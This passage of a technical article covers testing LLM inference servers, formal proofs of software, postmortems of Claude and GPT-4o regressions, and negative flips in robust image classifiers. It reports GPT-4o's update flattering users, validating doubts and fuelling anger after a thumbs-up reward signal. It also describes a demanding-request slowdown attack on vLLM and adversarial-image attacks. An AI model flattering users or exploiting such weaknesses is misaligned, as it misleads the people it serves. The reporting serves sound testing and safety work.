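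The first difference between the two answers to the outfit problem is harmless. One has "24 times 2" where the other has "24 multiplied by 2". If the model assigned these phrases about the same probability, Algorithm 1 would classify the case as a false positive, even though the final answer is wrong. Algorithm 1 checks only the first difference, and a near-tie there can lead to a serious error later.

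Repeating the test with VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1, a vLLM setting that keeps results independent of how requests are grouped, can help distinguish rounding from a cache bug. If the wrong answers persist, rounding is not the cause. If they disappear, rounding becomes the more likely explanation, though the setting might also change the timing that a cache bug needs. The tester should therefore also fill freed cache blocks with a distinctive value and check whether any later request reads it before overwriting it.

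### A slowdown and a delayed crash

In a second vLLM case, one client made the server almost unusable for everyone else. The researchers first measured the time to first token, the delay before an answer begins, for eight ordinary clients. They then added a client that sent the same valid but demanding request over and over for 47 minutes, one at a time.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
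| Ordinary requests that received a first token | 3,618 | 16 | 3,552 |
| Median time to first token | 12.1 ms | 18.8 s | 12.2 ms |

The paper reports a 1,361-fold increase, but these medians imply an increase of about 1,550-fold. Both figures understate the problem because they include only the 16 requests that received a token. After those, no ordinary request made progress until the attack stopped. A test oracle should therefore count unanswered requests as well as measure delays. Error rates would not have revealed the problem, because the server reported no errors.

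The demanding request delayed the ordinary ones by creating extra work for the engine core process, which every request depends on. The operating system also kept interrupting that process, and the GPU sat idle between steps. A fairer queue inside vLLM could not have fixed this, because the scheduler was not running.

The SGLang server crashed on a combination of requests that it could handle separately. Eleven requests to the base model arrived together and created about 35,000 tokens of prefill work. Requests of very different lengths then arrived for the base model and two adapters, including six for one adapter within a few milliseconds. After that, the scheduler's record of active adapters no longer matched the adapters in memory. The server built an invalid batch and shut down when an internal check failed.

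The server crashed some time after the requests that caused the failure, so the log showed normal work and successful answers until just before the crash. A developer who examined only the last request would have missed the cause. GRIEF had saved all 53 events with their times, and replaying them crashed a new server in about ten seconds.

### Replaying a trace as a regression test

A saved trace can also serve as a regression test. After a fix, developers can run the trace on every new version, run the victim's prompt alone on the same version, and use Algorithm 1 to compare the two answers. Both answers must come from the new version because an updated model may legitimately answer differently from the old one. For a slowdown, the test compares delays and the number of completed requests with and without the attacker. For a crash, it checks that the server still answers a simple question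 after the trace has run.

The threshold for failure should be lower than in the original search. Suppose a cache fault appears in half of all runs and the tester repeats the trace nine times. GRIEF's two-thirds rule requires at least six failures, which happens with a probability of

(84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 2<sup>9</sup> = 130/512 ≈ 25%.

The rule would dismiss this real bug about three times out of four. That may be acceptable when a fuzzer produces thousands of suspicious traces and developers have time for only a few. For a trace that has already exposed a bug, one failure in nine runs is enough to justify an investigation, and the chance of at least one failure in those nine runs is 99.8%.

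If a trace is replayed against a faster version of the server, the first request may finish before the second arrives. The test would then pass even if the bug remains, because the requests no longer overlap. Testers should record whether the requests overlapped and also run variants with shorter and longer gaps between requests. The SGLang replay takes ten seconds, so it can run for every release, while a new eight-hour search could run overnight.

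### What GRIEF misses

GRIEF's results come from two inference servers, one type of GPU and mostly one small model. A large model may run on many GPUs or machines, which exchange data in ways these tests did not cover. GRIEF's cache checks depend on information that some servers do not provide. GRIEF sends only valid requests, so it would not have found the overflow in vLLM's video decoder.

The evaluation examines three failures in detail but does not compare GRIEF with a simpler method, such as sending random requests for eight hours. It is therefore unclear how much the mutations contributed. GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes and fewer than 200 attempts, so a random load test might have found it too.

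Other fuzzers test the code below the server. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2023) looked for memory errors in the C and C++ routines that TensorFlow and PyTorch use for calculations. These routines declare the types of data they accept, which IvySyn used to generate inputs of the right type with unusual values. These inputs reached more of the code than random bytes would have.

A crash in an internal routine matters less if no outside program can trigger it. IvySyn therefore tried to generate a short program, usually in Python, that caused the same crash through the framework's public functions. The method found 61 vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVE numbers. In the blog post *IvySyn*, Christou (2023) called the number surprisingly large, given that Google was already testing TensorFlow continuously.

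Even a working Python example does not show that a customer can attack a deployed system, because an inference server may never pass customer data to the faulty function. IvySyn also relied on crashes and memory errors to detect bugs, so it would miss a plausible but wrong answer, unlike GRIEF or the steered fuzzing that Stevens and colleagues used to find misread photographs.

### What formal proof can establish

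Fuzzers try only a sample of possible inputs. A file of eight bytes has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible contents, and testing all of them at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers.

Formal proofs of software security properties used to take experts years. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements, for example that a test program never makes an invalid memory access, and then proved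 them.

Nobody could review all the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) by hand, but a separate program called Rocq checked every one. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that this kind of checking makes language models suitable for writing proofs, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step and the model has to try again. People then need to trust only the small checker and the statement it checked.

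The work also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers usually favour small files because these are faster to process. Attackers don't need to keep files small for speed, and vLLM's default download limit of 256 MB would allow a 64 MB file.

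The proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few data centres use, and they assume a simplified model of Linux. The failures GRIEF found in inference servers involve several processes, a GPU and overlapping requests. A formally verified image decoder could remove one way to attack a server, but it would not prevent the scheduler from mixing up adapters.

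A proof also depends on the property someone chose. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that people must first specify how a program should behave and cannot foresee everything. A server could be proven never to crash and still answer 63 instead of 87. A better specification is difficult to write. An ordinary server breaks the obvious rule, that other users' requests never affect an answer, because rounding depends on the batch. A more useful rule would be that the server never reads a cache block before filling it for the current request or for another request whose results the current one may share. This rule allows rounding differences but forbids stale data. A fuzzer could also use it as an oracle.

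Knowing the rule does not always make fuzzing effective, however. For Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could rediscover 21 known bugs that made programs break their own rules, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) lists the results for each method:

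| Method | Source code only | Source code and the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Code review by the model | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |

In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that the code obeys the rule and looks for the point where the argument fails. No checker verifies the argument, so the method can find bugs but cannot show that there are none. The scores may be too high, because recent Claude models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. But memory cannot explain the gain from the second column, since the bugs were the same in both.

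Proofs also need regression testing. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for memory operations that passed an automatic prover seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the prover's latest version could no longer complete the proof. Ochem, who works for a company that sells such tools, estimated that repairing the proof by hand would take several days and gave the task to an AI agent. A failed proof can therefore mean that an update introduced a bug or only that the prover needs more guidance, and developers have to find out which before releasing the new version.

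## Updates to Claude and GPT-4o that passed their release tests

Between April 2025 and April 2026, seven changes that made Claude or ChatGPT worse passed their makers' release checks. None of them involved an attacker. Six were changes Anthropic made to the software around its Claude models, and the seventh was a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Misrouted requests and corrupted tokens

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Customers can use the models through Anthropic's own service or two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Any change to the servers therefore has to work on several combinations of chip and platform. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

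The routing fault began on 5 August, when routing software started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. These servers gave worse answers to the short requests. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally caused many more short requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

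The share was much lower on the cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A low rate per request can affect many people because, even at a constant 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independently routed requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

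Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. If 80 of 10,000 requests go to the wrong server, the average across all requests is the same whether 80 people each get one poor answer or one person gets 80.

Engineers could have detected this fault from only the length of each request and the type of server that handled it, without judging the quality of the answers. The number of short requests on the long-context servers should have been zero.

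On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. According to a status notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the resulting problems with Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, until Anthropic rolled back an update to its inference software on 28 August. Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted tokens until 2 September.

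Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. That test would catch a Thai word in an English answer but not a syntax error written in ordinary characters. A tester could find syntax errors by running the generated code through a parser, a program that checks whether code follows the rules of its language.

### How a repair exposed a compiler bug

The third fault affected how TPU servers chose tokens. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. This requires sorting the probabilities, and the server has to coordinate the sorting across several chips because Anthropic's models are too large for one. The server used a faster method, approximate top-k, which looks for the *k* most probable tokens and accepts some errors among the least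 probable of them.

The fault developed in four steps:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when the sampler should always choose it. They added a workaround for this case.
2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to mixed precision. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers. By default, the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different operations could therefore disagree about which token was the most probable.
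3. In late August, they deployed a rewritten sampler that fixed the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer necessary. The postmortem dates this change to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.
4. Without the workaround, a separate compiler bug became visible. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

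Mixed precision can make a sampler discard the most probable token. Suppose one operation uses 32-bit numbers and finds that the highest probability is 0.4010. The next operation keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least 0.4010. Around 0.4, the bf16 format can store 0.4004 and 0.4023 but nothing in between, so it rounds the top token's probability down to 0.4004, and the sampler discards the token.

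The bug in approximate top-k was harder to find because its effects depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. They rolled it back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use.

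The engineers needed a test for what the workaround had guaranteed, that the most probable token always remains available to the sampler. A comment in the code would not have prevented this, because they had not forgotten what the workaround was for. The test can generate random lists of probabilities, run the selection on a TPU and compare the results with those from an ordinary processor, where the same code worked correctly. It can run without a language model, but it needs to cover many batch sizes and use the same compiled program as the production system, with the debugging tools off. It should allow small differences among the least probable tokens, where rounding can change the selection, but fail if a token that is clearly the most probable is missing.

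### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes, made in March and April 2026. The problems came from Claude Code, the program that sends a user's instructions and files to the model and carries out the actions specified in its replies. The model servers worked correctly this time.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting influences how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster for most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss of capability acceptable, but users disagreed.

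The company then added startup notices and a more visible control, but most users stayed on the default. On 7 April it reversed the change. A release gate can measure this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how much quality to give up for speed.

The change of 26 March was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. The servers cache the processed conversation for a limited time, so after a long break they have to process all of it again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, said this could use up a significant part of a user's allowance if the conversation had reached 900,000 tokens.

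Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also did so on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was working on a task, even the reasoning behind that task disappeared. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the servers from reusing their cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

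This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests of small parts of the program, end-to-end tests of the whole, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it even harder for the company's engineers to notice. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

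Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. His habits may be unusual, but a state can be common among users even if tests rarely cover it.

A regression test can check for this bug without an hour's wait by replacing the program's clock with a simulated one, moving it forward 61 minutes and inspecting the requests that Claude Code sends. The first request after the break is the same with or without the bug, because both versions keep only the latest block of reasoning, but requests differ from the second onwards. A test that resumed the session and sent a single message would therefore have passed despite the bug.

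The third change, on 16 April, came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write long answers. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions.

After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. It also said the line had done harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line at a time can miss such combined effects, and a 40-line prompt has 780 possible pairs of lines to test.

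Outside evidence broadly supports Anthropic's account without confirming every part of it. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had become quicker to edit files and did less research first. That pattern fits the lower effort setting and the lost reasoning, but her data cannot separate their effects. A Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after 20 April. The user's workaround seemed to improve the results, but this is weak evidence because the workaround targeted several suspected problems at once.

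### The GPT-4o update and its user trial

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 29 April and 2 May, OpenAI published accounts of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later, longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened in training. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's answers with several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The new signal and the other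 changes had each looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The finished model then went through four main kinds of check.

| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations with fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including those on behaviour | None specifically measured sycophancy |
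| Safety evaluations | Did not block the release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users receives the new version | Users seemed to like it | Relied on ratings, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

OpenAI's account of 29 April does not mention the testers' doubts. In its later account, OpenAI admits that it released the model despite those doubts because users in the trial had responded positively, and calls this the wrong decision.

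The testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, three employees recalled that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about the new model's sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, management approved the release to prioritise engagement.

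A larger user trial would probably not have helped. If people tend to rate flattery higher, more participants would only confirm more firmly that they prefer the flattering model. The trial also measured thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. This means it partly tested whether the training had worked, and it could not show whether the training was well designed.

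OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder notes that the restored version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy, so a test for sycophancy needs a fixed threshold as well as a comparison with the previous model.

### Why the tests missed these faults

An average can hide a serious fault in a small share of requests. Suppose correctly routed requests score 80 on a benchmark and misrouted ones score 60. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score is

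0.992 × 80 + 0.008 × 60 = 79.84.

The 0.16-point drop is smaller than the effect of one question in a 500-question test. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would have fallen only to 76.8. If the evaluation sent its questions directly to a correctly configured server, it would have shown no drop.

Averaging over several evaluations has a similar effect. If the score on one of 20 evaluations falls by three points and the others don't change, the average falls by 0.15 points. A team can reduce this problem by setting a limit for each evaluation and looking for negative flips, the individual cases that have become worse. But more limits mean more false alarms, unless each evaluation has enough questions to distinguish a real drop from noise.

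Another reason Anthropic gives for its benchmarks missing the faults of 2025 is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a corrupted token appears in the middle of a calculation and the model corrects itself, a benchmark that grades only the final answer will count the case as a success, even though the user still sees the corrupted token. Checks of intermediate output, such as the test for unexpected characters, are more sensitive to this kind of fault.

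Several of the faults also occurred only in states that ordinary tests did not create. The compiler bug required certain batch sizes, and the cache bug required an idle session. Evaluations usually start with a fresh conversation because this makes results easier to compare. Testers could run a smaller set of questions in resumed sessions and in very long or interrupted conversations.

Engineers did not always test the same program that users had. Many Anthropic employees used a version of Claude Code intended for trying new features. During the investigation of the compiler bug, turning on the debugging tools could change the result. Heavy internal use can then give false reassurance, because it adds many hours of testing to a version that users don't have.

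Overlapping changes made the symptoms harder to trace. The table shows how long each fault lasted, counted from the first deployment to the first fix or rollback for the affected model.

| Fault | Start | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted tokens, Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Approximate top-k, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
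| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |

On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort, but the cache bug remained for another three days. Users with old sessions could still have reported that Claude was forgetful after the company had fixed one cause of their complaints. An engineer might then have wrongly concluded that the effort setting was not to blame. In August 2025, symptoms varied between users and platforms, and Anthropic did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change.

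A log of which changes applied to each request makes such connections easier to find. Engineers can then compare complaint rates for sessions with and without each change. If they introduce changes at separate times to random groups of users, they can estimate each change's effect more reliably.

Privacy rules generally barred Anthropic's engineers from reading a conversation unless the user had submitted it as feedback, so they often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. These rules protect users, and loosening them would create a new risk, but much of the useful evidence does not include the text of a conversation. A sudden rise in uncached tokens after a break could have pointed to the cache bug, and a count of reasoning blocks per request could have confirmed it.

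Both companies learned much of what they knew from complaints. Complaints are a slow and uneven source because early ones look like the usual dissatisfaction, and people who run Claude Code in automated workflows may not notice a decline until a later task fails.

### Remedies and their results

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic announced evaluations that could better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Testing the live service matters because tests before release cannot detect later changes in routing. The company also planned tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

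These measures did not prevent the problems of 2026. In the Hacker News thread *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one user asked why the new production evaluations had not caught them. Judging by Anthropic's account, an evaluation that sent well-formed requests to the model servers would have passed, because the servers and their API were unaffected. To detect the cache bug, an evaluation would have had to run through the public version of Claude Code and include idle sessions. The April postmortem reported no server faults, which is consistent with the earlier remedies having worked on the servers but does not prove that they did.

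In April 2026, Anthropic announced a second set of remedies:

- More employees would use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further ablations of individual lines.
- Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would have a soak period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.
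- The company's automated code reviewer would receive more of the related source code.

During a soak period, a new version runs for a fixed time before the company releases it more widely, so that slow faults can appear. A day would have been long enough for many sessions to sit idle for an hour and then resume. But a soak period only helps if somebody measures the right thing. The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks before the load-balancing change made it much worse.

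Some evidence supports the change to code review. Anthropic gave its reviewer the faulty cache change again, together with the other source code it needed for context. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, and the postmortem does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of code changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. That figure does not show how many serious bugs the comments prevented.

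In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar say that a designated owner has to approve every change to the system prompt, and that each model has its own version of the prompt. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases for the automated reviewer, so that later versions of the reviewer can still catch it. The team also writes evaluations for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. Wu replied "We don't have complete confidence" when Willison asked whether they could be certain that a prompt change was an improvement.

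These tests became more important as people wrote less of the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code by October 2026, and nobody on the team had a complete mental picture of the program. One code change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The cache bug had arisen from an interaction between Claude Code, Anthropic's servers and the model's reasoning. Reviewers who know only one of these parts may miss such an interaction.

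In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. The company also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

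Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to score well in ways that users would not notice as an improvement. The results from real conversations are more informative than those from the fixed set, but less informative if the same kind of grader scored them.

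The system card also shows that a known regression does not necessarily stop a release. The main GPT-5 model performed significantly worse than GPT-4o in tests of two kinds of forbidden content: threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. After its researchers read the answers, OpenAI judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. It promised improvements in both categories.

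For a ChatGPT update on 3 October 2025, OpenAI created new evaluation sets and published a comparison with the 15 August version. Such tests can cover a problem the company already knows about, but reward signals can produce habits that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how one signal encouraged its models to mention goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI removed the signal, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In ordinary use, GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

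## Errors and successful attacks that appear only after a model update

Anthropic's broader tests eventually revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, but an update can introduce new errors even when every average rises. Cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong are called negative flips. For example, an antivirus program may detect more malware overall after an update yet miss a file that it blocked the week before. Similarly, an attack that failed against the old model may succeed against the new one, even if the new model resists more attacks overall.

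### Counting negative flips

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate in 2021, in a paper on image classifiers. Suppose a test set has *m* cases. Case *j* consists of an input *x<sub>j</sub>* and its correct label *y<sub>j</sub>*, and ŷ<sub>old</sub> and ŷ<sub>new</sub> are the labels that the two models assign. The rate is

NF = (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> 1[ŷ<sub>old</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) = y<sub>j</sub> and ŷ<sub>new</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) ≠ y<sub>j</sub>].

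The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases. A positive flip is an error by the old model that the new model corrects. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

### Counting robustness negative flips

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to adversarial examples. For each test image, an attack program searches for a slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies. It tries to solve

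max L(y, f(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the largest change allowed. Let *x′<sub>j</sub>* be the result of this search against the old model and *x″<sub>j</sub>* the result against the new one. The robustness negative flip rate is

RNF = (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> 1[ŷ<sub>old</sub>(x′<sub>j</sub>) = y<sub>j</sub> and ŷ<sub>new</sub>(x″<sub>j</sub>) ≠ y<sub>j</sub>].

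The formula uses two different altered images because the tester has to optimise the attack separately against each model. Models can have different weaknesses, so an alteration that fools one may not fool the other. If the tester tested only *x′<sub>j</sub>* on the new model, the count would include a flip only when an attack that had failed against the old model happened to work on the new one.

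An image counts as resistant if the search for a successful alteration fails, but such an alteration may still exist. Some images that appear to become vulnerable after an update may therefore have been vulnerable before it. A tester can estimate how many by attacking the same model twice from different random starting points and counting the images on which the two runs disagree.

### Replacing one robust classifier with another

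Angioni and colleagues measured both rates on seven image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. They ran the attack on 2,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They ranked the models from M1, the least robust, to M7, the most robust. Even against M7, the attack succeeded on 36.7% of the images.

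Every pair of models was then treated as an update. Replacing a model with a more robust one still produced robustness negative flips, meaning images that became attackable, on roughly 2% to 6% of the images. Replacing M3 with M5 produced one of the highest rates, 6.30%. The robust error, which is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, still fell from 41.55% to 40.65% because another 7.20% of the images became resistant.

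| | Attack succeeds on M5 | Attack fails on M5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds on M3** | 687 | 144 | 831 |
| **Attack fails on M3** | 126 | 1,043 | 1,169 |
| **Total** | 813 | 1,187 | 2,000 |

M5 resisted attack on 18 more images than M3, while 270 images changed status. If each of those 270 had been equally likely to change in either direction, a difference of about √270 ≈ 16 would have been typical. The test therefore gives little evidence that M5 is more robust than M3 in general, but it identifies 126 images on which the update made an attack possible.

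Different research groups built these models, using different architectures and training methods. Successive versions of one product may resemble each other more, so their flip rates could be lower.

### Training a new model to preserve correct answers

Yan and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce ordinary negative flips, called positive-congruent training (PCT). The training program looks for a model *f* that minimises

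Σ<sub>i</sub> { L(y<sub>i</sub>, f(x<sub>i</sub>)) + λ · (α + β · 1[ŷ<sub>old</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub>]) · ½‖f(x<sub>i</sub>) − f<sub>old</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)‖² }.

- **L(y, f(x))** is the ordinary loss, which rewards correct answers.
- **½‖f(x) − f<sub>old</sub>(x)‖²** measures how far the new model's scores for the ten classes are from the old model's scores.
- **α** sets the penalty for differing from the old model on any image.
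- **β** adds a further penalty on images that the old model classified correctly.
- **λ** sets the weight of both penalties relative to the ordinary loss.

With α = 1 and β = 5, for example, the penalty for the same difference in scores is six times as large on an image that the old model got right as on one it got wrong.

PCT uses only unaltered images, so nothing in the formula rewards resistance to attack. Angioni and colleagues therefore developed robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), which minimises

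Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>x′<sub>i</sub></sub> { γ · L(y<sub>i</sub>, f(x′<sub>i</sub>)) + α · ½‖f(x′<sub>i</sub>) − f<sub>src</sub>(x′<sub>i</sub>)‖² + β · 1[ŷ<sub>old</sub>(x′<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub>] · ½‖f(x′<sub>i</sub>) − f<sub>old</sub>(x′<sub>i</sub>)‖² }.

- **max** means that the program first searches for the permitted alteration that makes the whole expression as large as possible, and then adjusts the model to reduce it. Training on such images is called adversarial training.
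- **γ** is the weight of the correct label, here on the altered image.
- **α** keeps the model close to *f<sub>src</sub>*, a more robust model that already exists and serves as the starting point. PCT pulls the new model towards the old one even where the old one is wrong, and this term avoids that.
- **β** keeps the model close to the old one, but only on altered images that the old model still classifies correctly.

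The three weights add up to 1. In the experiments γ was 0.05 or 0.1, so most of the weight was on imitating the two existing models.

The researchers tested both methods on ten updates in which the new model was more accurate and more robust than the old one. They also tried PCAT, a simpler combination of PCT with adversarial training. Each method trained the new model further. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, from simply replacing the old model with the new one. Negative numbers are improvements.

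| | PCT | PCAT | RCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered images | −4.62 | −2.59 | −1.62 |
| Negative flips | −1.58 | −1.12 | −1.00 |
| Robust error | +15.14 | +4.38 | +0.29 |
| Robustness negative flips | +11.05 | +2.16 | −0.18 |

PCT greatly reduced negative flips on unaltered images but made robustness much worse. The worst case was the replacement of M2 by M5. A team that tested only unaltered images would have seen the error fall from 12.89% to 5.35% and negative flips fall from 3.27% to 1.12%, but would have missed the rise in robust error from 40.65% to 84.05%.

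RCAT avoided this damage, but it reduced robustness flips by an average of only 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four images in 2,000. In three of the ten updates, it produced more of these flips than plain replacement did. It had a clearer benefit for ordinary negative flips, which it cut from about 2.9% to 1.9% with almost no loss of robustness. PCAT achieved the largest single reduction in robustness flips, from 5.15% to 3.15% when M3 replaced M2, but it did worse than RCAT on average.

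### What the consistency theorem promises

Angioni and colleagues also proved a theorem about training under a rule against regressions. Suppose the training program chooses the model with the lowest average loss on *n* examples, but may consider only models whose loss on the cases the old model got right stays below a limit. Let *f̂* be the model it chooses and *f\** the best permitted model if the program could see every possible case. With high probability,

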